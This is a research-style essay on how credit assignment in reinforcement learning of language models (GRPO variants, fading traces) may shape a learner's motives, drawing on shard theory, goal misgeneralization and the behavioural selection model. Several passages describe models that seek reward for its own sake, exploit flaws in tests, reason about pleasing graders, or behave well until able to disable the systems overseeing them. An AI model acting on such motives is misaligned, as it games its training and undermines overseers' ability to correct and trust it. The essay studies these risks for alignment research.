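Weights that depend on the chosen word can also introduce a bias. Suppose an answer is already going well. Its chance of success is 0.75, compared with a baseline of 0.25, and the model is about to write "So" or "Thus" with equal probability. The choice makes no difference to the outcome. With equal weights, the average push on the choice is zero. If "So" has a weight of 0.83 and "Thus" has 1.03, the average push towards "Thus" is

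$$0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1.03 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.83 \times 0.5) = 0.025$$

Training would favour "Thus" even though it doesn't help. This is the same unsupervised bias that Frémaux and colleagues found in reward-modulated synapses. In answers that are going badly, training would push against "Thus" instead, so much of the bias may cancel out. A weight based only on the text before the token, such as the model's uncertainty, doesn't cause this bias, because the weight is the same whichever word the model chooses.

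Changing the sign of the credit does far more damage than changing its size. He et al. told the model the correct answer and recorded whether each token became more or less likely. For the tokens with the largest shifts, they then set the sign of the credit by the direction of the shift instead of by the answer's advantage. This reversed the credit of only 1.5 to 5 per cent of tokens, depending on the threshold. In every case, training collapsed within about 30 updates, and the model filled its answers with repeated words such as "the" and "but".

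### Shorter answers and uneven baselines

The length limit may account for some of the gains. Mou and colleagues limited training answers to 2,048 tokens for their two smaller models. A model that reaches the limit before stating its result gets no reward, so it can improve by writing less. S-trace shortened answers more than any other method they tested, and GRPO-λ also shortened them faster than GRPO did. Mou and colleagues suggest that better credit removed unnecessary reasoning, but the models may also have learned to finish within the limit. Training with a much higher limit would help separate the two explanations.

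Results for models with the same name show how much such settings matter. After training with S-trace, the Qwen3-4B of Mou and colleagues solved 57 per cent of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts. In tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B solved a reported 71 per cent per attempt before they trained it. They let the model write up to 30,720 tokens, which probably explains much of the difference. Their method beat GRPO even though it made answers longer, from about 10,000 to 11,500 tokens during training, so shorter answers can't explain every gain from uneven credit.

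In all these studies, the researchers who proposed a method also trained the GRPO models they compared it with. Hu and colleagues report the variation between three training runs for DATC but not for GRPO. Mou and colleagues give averages over three runs for their two smaller models but don't report the variation between runs for the 8-billion-parameter one. Parthasarathi and colleagues give single scores, so readers can't tell which of their smaller gains would appear again in a second run.

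The mathematics experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, and DATC used models with at most 14 billion. Larger models could benefit less from uneven credit if their trainers use bigger batches, because averaging over more answers already separates useful tokens from useless ones. But larger models could also benefit more, because they write longer answers with more irrelevant tokens.

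## Does the way credit spreads affect what a learner comes to want?

The way credit spreads may affect what a learner comes to want, but the evidence is indirect. One argument is that a reward strengthens whatever thoughts were active and credited, so the spread of credit helps determine which motives form. The opposing argument is that training keeps whatever earns the most reward, and that the credit rule mainly affects how quickly and noisily this happens.

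Two learners can do the same thing for different reasons. One mouse may push a lever to get water, while another has come to like pushing it. Once both are no longer thirsty, only the second keeps pushing. A motive, in this sense, is what a learner keeps pursuing when the situation changes.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar ambiguity in a video game where the only reward was 10 points for getting a coin at the right end of each level. The agent learned to reach the end, but when the experimenters moved the coin, it often missed the coin and ran to the end anyway, as if it had learned to move right rather than to get the coin. Agents made this mistake less often when more of their training levels had the coin in a random place. The training levels therefore affected the agent's motive, but the paper did not compare credit rules.

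### Reward can strengthen thoughts as well as actions

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory describes human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions. Shards form through reward and become active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the AI research centre CHAI, gives the example of someone who finds a friend's smile rewarding. When the friend smiles, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke.

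Credit can also link several steps. An overview called *Shard Theory* gives the example of a baby whose crying brings a red lollipop within reach, and who then grabs and eats it. The reward strengthens both the crying and the eating. If the thoughts behind these actions were about the lollipop, the baby comes to want lollipops rather than activity in its own reward circuits.

Turner makes a similar claim about artificial learners. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot's network was processing rubbish and bins at the time, the update strengthens those computations. The robot could later find out about the button and still not want to press it.

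The effect depends on what the learner was thinking about when it earned the reward. A language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If it thinks about how to please the grader while solving a problem correctly, the update that reinforces the solution can also strengthen that thought.

A related proposal is that the brain gives credit to the concept that is active when a reward arrives. Someone who bites into an unexpectedly good cake comes to value the idea of eating that cake, and may later plan to buy one. But the timing varies with the kind of event. Nausea makes people avoid foods they ate a few hours earlier, and bad food takes roughly that long to make them ill. The brain cells that represent tastes seem to stay eligible for credit over that period. A child who eats mushrooms and later gets carsick may therefore hate mushrooms for years.

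Not all wants form this way, however. *Shard Theory*, a critique with the same name as the theory, argues that the theory fits simple conditioning but neglects top-down influences, which can make values less dependent on the situations where people learned them. Someone who decides to eat more healthily may come to see dozens of foods differently without a separate reward for each. Dopamine doesn't always create a want either. In rats, artificial dopamine bursts helped link a cue to the next event without making the cue itself valuable.

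### What would each credit rule predict?

If the reinforcement argument is right, a trace that lasts about a second should favour motives tied to the last cues and movements before a reward. The baby would learn to want a lollipop in front of it well before it learned to value looking for one.

Learned predictions could then extend the motive to earlier steps. Someone who takes out a phone to read messages may eventually reach for it with no message in mind, because reaching has so often come before something enjoyable that they now want to do it for its own sake.

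Uniform credit would apply to the plan at the start of an answer as well as its execution at the end, so it could strengthen a general motive that guides the whole answer, such as finding the correct solution. It could also strengthen a motive that merely accompanies success, much as it can make an incidental style more common. If plans to please the grader and plans to solve the problem lead to correct answers equally often, uniform credit would not favour either.

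Compared with uniform credit, a short trace can strengthen or weaken a motive, depending on when its cue is visible. Suppose a level of the coin game takes 200 steps and the coin is visible only during the last 20. Running right can get credit at every step, but heading for the coin can get credit only while the coin is in view. Under uniform credit, heading for the coin gets a tenth as much total credit as running right. With a decay factor of 0.9 per step and one reward at the end, it gets 88 per cent as much, because most of the credit falls on the last 20 steps. The fading trace should therefore produce an agent that cares more about the coin than uniform credit would. If the coin were visible only at the start, the prediction would reverse.

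Fading can also change which outcome the learner prefers, as it did in the coin-flip task. Suppose a mouse can push one lever for a drop of water after one second, or another for three drops after three seconds, and has no learned predictions to help it. A trace with a time constant of 1 s shrinks more than sevenfold in the extra two seconds. Even if three drops trigger three times as much dopamine, the mouse learns to prefer the single drop, whereas with uniform credit it would learn to prefer the three drops.

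### Does training select the same motive anyway?

The behavioural selection model starts from what survives training. It asks which patterns of thought lead to actions that make training keep those patterns. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds that could do equally well:

- A model may want reward, or continued influence over its own future behaviour, for its own sake.
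- It may want that influence as a means to some long-term goal.
- It may have a collection of narrower goals and habits that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

A model with a long-term goal and a model with narrow habits could act alike in training but differently in use. The first might behave well until it had a chance to disable the systems that oversee it, while the second might never try to disable them.

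On the selection view, the credit rule shouldn't matter much in the long run. Unbiased rules produce the same average update with different amounts of noise, so if one motive reliably earns more reward than the rest, training should eventually favour it under any of these rules.

Some people who replied to Turner similarly argue that training still favours policies that obtain reward, even though a trained policy need not aim at it. *Reward is the optimization target* adds that the people who design training methods also select for high reward. A commenter on that reply doubts that this human selection is strong enough to produce policies that care about reward.

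Critics also object that Turner's argument applies mainly to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as REINFORCE and GRPO. A learner that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward.

Selection for reward also selects for pursuing anything that always accompanies the reward. If the rewarded object is the only red object in every training level, an agent that seeks red things does as well as one that seeks the intended object. Selection can rule out motives that do badly, but it doesn't distinguish among those that do equally well. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people mostly want food, friends and comfort rather than as many descendants as possible. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation space* likewise argues that training determines motives less tightly than actions.

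### How could a credit rule break a tie?

Changing what each action gets credit for could favour one motive over another. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares a model that wants a high reward for the whole answer with one in which each action aims only at its own return. If the only reward comes at the end and isn't discounted, every action has the same return, so the two models behave alike and training can't favour either. Separate reward signals for different actions can favour the second motive, and so can clipping. Redwood Research considers this motive somewhat less plausible when each action is a single token, because a single token leaves little room for computation.

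When there are several rewards, the two motives can favour different actions if later rewards count for less. Without discounting, they favour the same action, because an action can't change rewards that have already arrived, so one that maximises the rewards still to come also maximises the total. The mouse that learned to prefer one early drop to three later ones is an example of the motives differing, because its fading trace worked like a discount.

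The speed of learning can also determine which motive a learner ends up with, because learning may stop once the learner succeeds reliably. Under GRPO, for example, an agent that already wins every game by running right gets no further training signal to value the coin. Similarly, when one cue already predicts a reward, an animal learns little about a second cue because little prediction error remains.

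*Physics of RL* proposes a simple model of this race. Some answers involve reasoning about the reward process, which the model calls reward-seeking, and the rest rely on a local skill that works for the task at hand. If $p$ is the share of reward-seeking answers, $a$ their success rate and $b$ the success rate of the rest, the average reward is

$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.01, $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.4. Reward-seeking works better, but the model rarely uses it. A policy-gradient update raises the log-odds of reward-seeking in proportion to $p(1-p)(a-b)$, or about 0.002. It raises the log-odds of success with the local skill in proportion to $(1-p)\,b\,(1-b)$, or about 0.24. The second increase is 120 times as large, so the local skill may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common.

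In this model, each quantity also has its own learning speed. The final share of reward-seeking answers depends on those speeds, which a credit rule could change. Suppose the first few tokens of a 500-token answer determine whether the language model reasons about the grader, and the model uses its local skill mainly in the last hundred. With a decay factor of 0.99 and no critic, each opening token gets less than 1 per cent of the credit given to the last token. The local skill then has an even larger head start than under uniform credit, and the slower motive may never catch up.

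Variety in the training tasks can have the opposite effect. If reward-seeking learned on one task helps on many others, but local skills don't transfer, reward-seeking strengthens relative to those skills as the number of tasks grows. All this is still theory. *Physics of RL* proposes testing it on small language models and warns against taking the details of its model too seriously.

The selection argument is strongest when one motive clearly leads to more reward than the others and the credit rule is unbiased. When several motives lead to about the same reward, the order in which they develop may determine which one lasts.

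### What experiment would settle it?

Most evidence concerns behaviour, which several motives could explain. Tang's mice repeated movements near the one that triggered dopamine, but this doesn't show that they wanted to make those movements. Language models sometimes exploit flaws in a test to earn a reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that such a model might want the reward, want to appear successful, or have habits that worked in training.

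Written reasoning doesn't settle what a model wants either. *Physics of RL* reports that reasoning about reward has emerged during training, but a model that writes about getting a higher reward may only mean that it wants to do the task well.

A better test would train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same reward and vary only the credit rule. The copies would then face situations where the possible motives lead to different actions. A brief search found no published experiment of this kind, though one may exist.

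*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has a useful way to measure what a learner comes to want. It trained simulated mice to find cheese and tested them where the cheese was no longer in its usual corner or on its usual dish. It also scored the mice on reaching the corner or the dish, which had never earned a reward by itself. That score helps distinguish a mouse with the wrong goal from one that can't find its way. But the study compared training methods and mixtures of levels, not ways of spreading credit.

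The coin game could be used for the missing experiment. One group of agents could learn with uniform credit and another with a fading trace. For both groups, the coin would be at the end of every training level and visible only when the agent is close. The experimenters would then move the coin and count how often each agent went for it. They should compare agents that win equally often in training, since an agent that has learned less might miss the coin for lack of skill. They would also need many runs of each kind, because chance could decide which of two equally successful motives develops first.

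If the reinforcement argument is right, the fading trace should produce more coin-seekers. If selection alone determines the motive, the two groups should do about equally well. But a difference could also mean that one rule produces more adaptable agents. To check, the experimenters could repeat the training with a different target that the agent can identify only from a cue at the start of the level. If the cue's location caused the difference, uniform credit should now do better.

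A language-model version could use training problems where the correct answer is always the one the grader accepts. In the test, the model would see a mistake in the grader's answer key and have to choose between the correct answer and the one that earns the reward. The model should have room to reason before it chooses, because reflection may also shape its motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* leaves reflection out of its main account but says it might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. If so, differences between credit rules could shrink or grow once a model reflects on what it wants.
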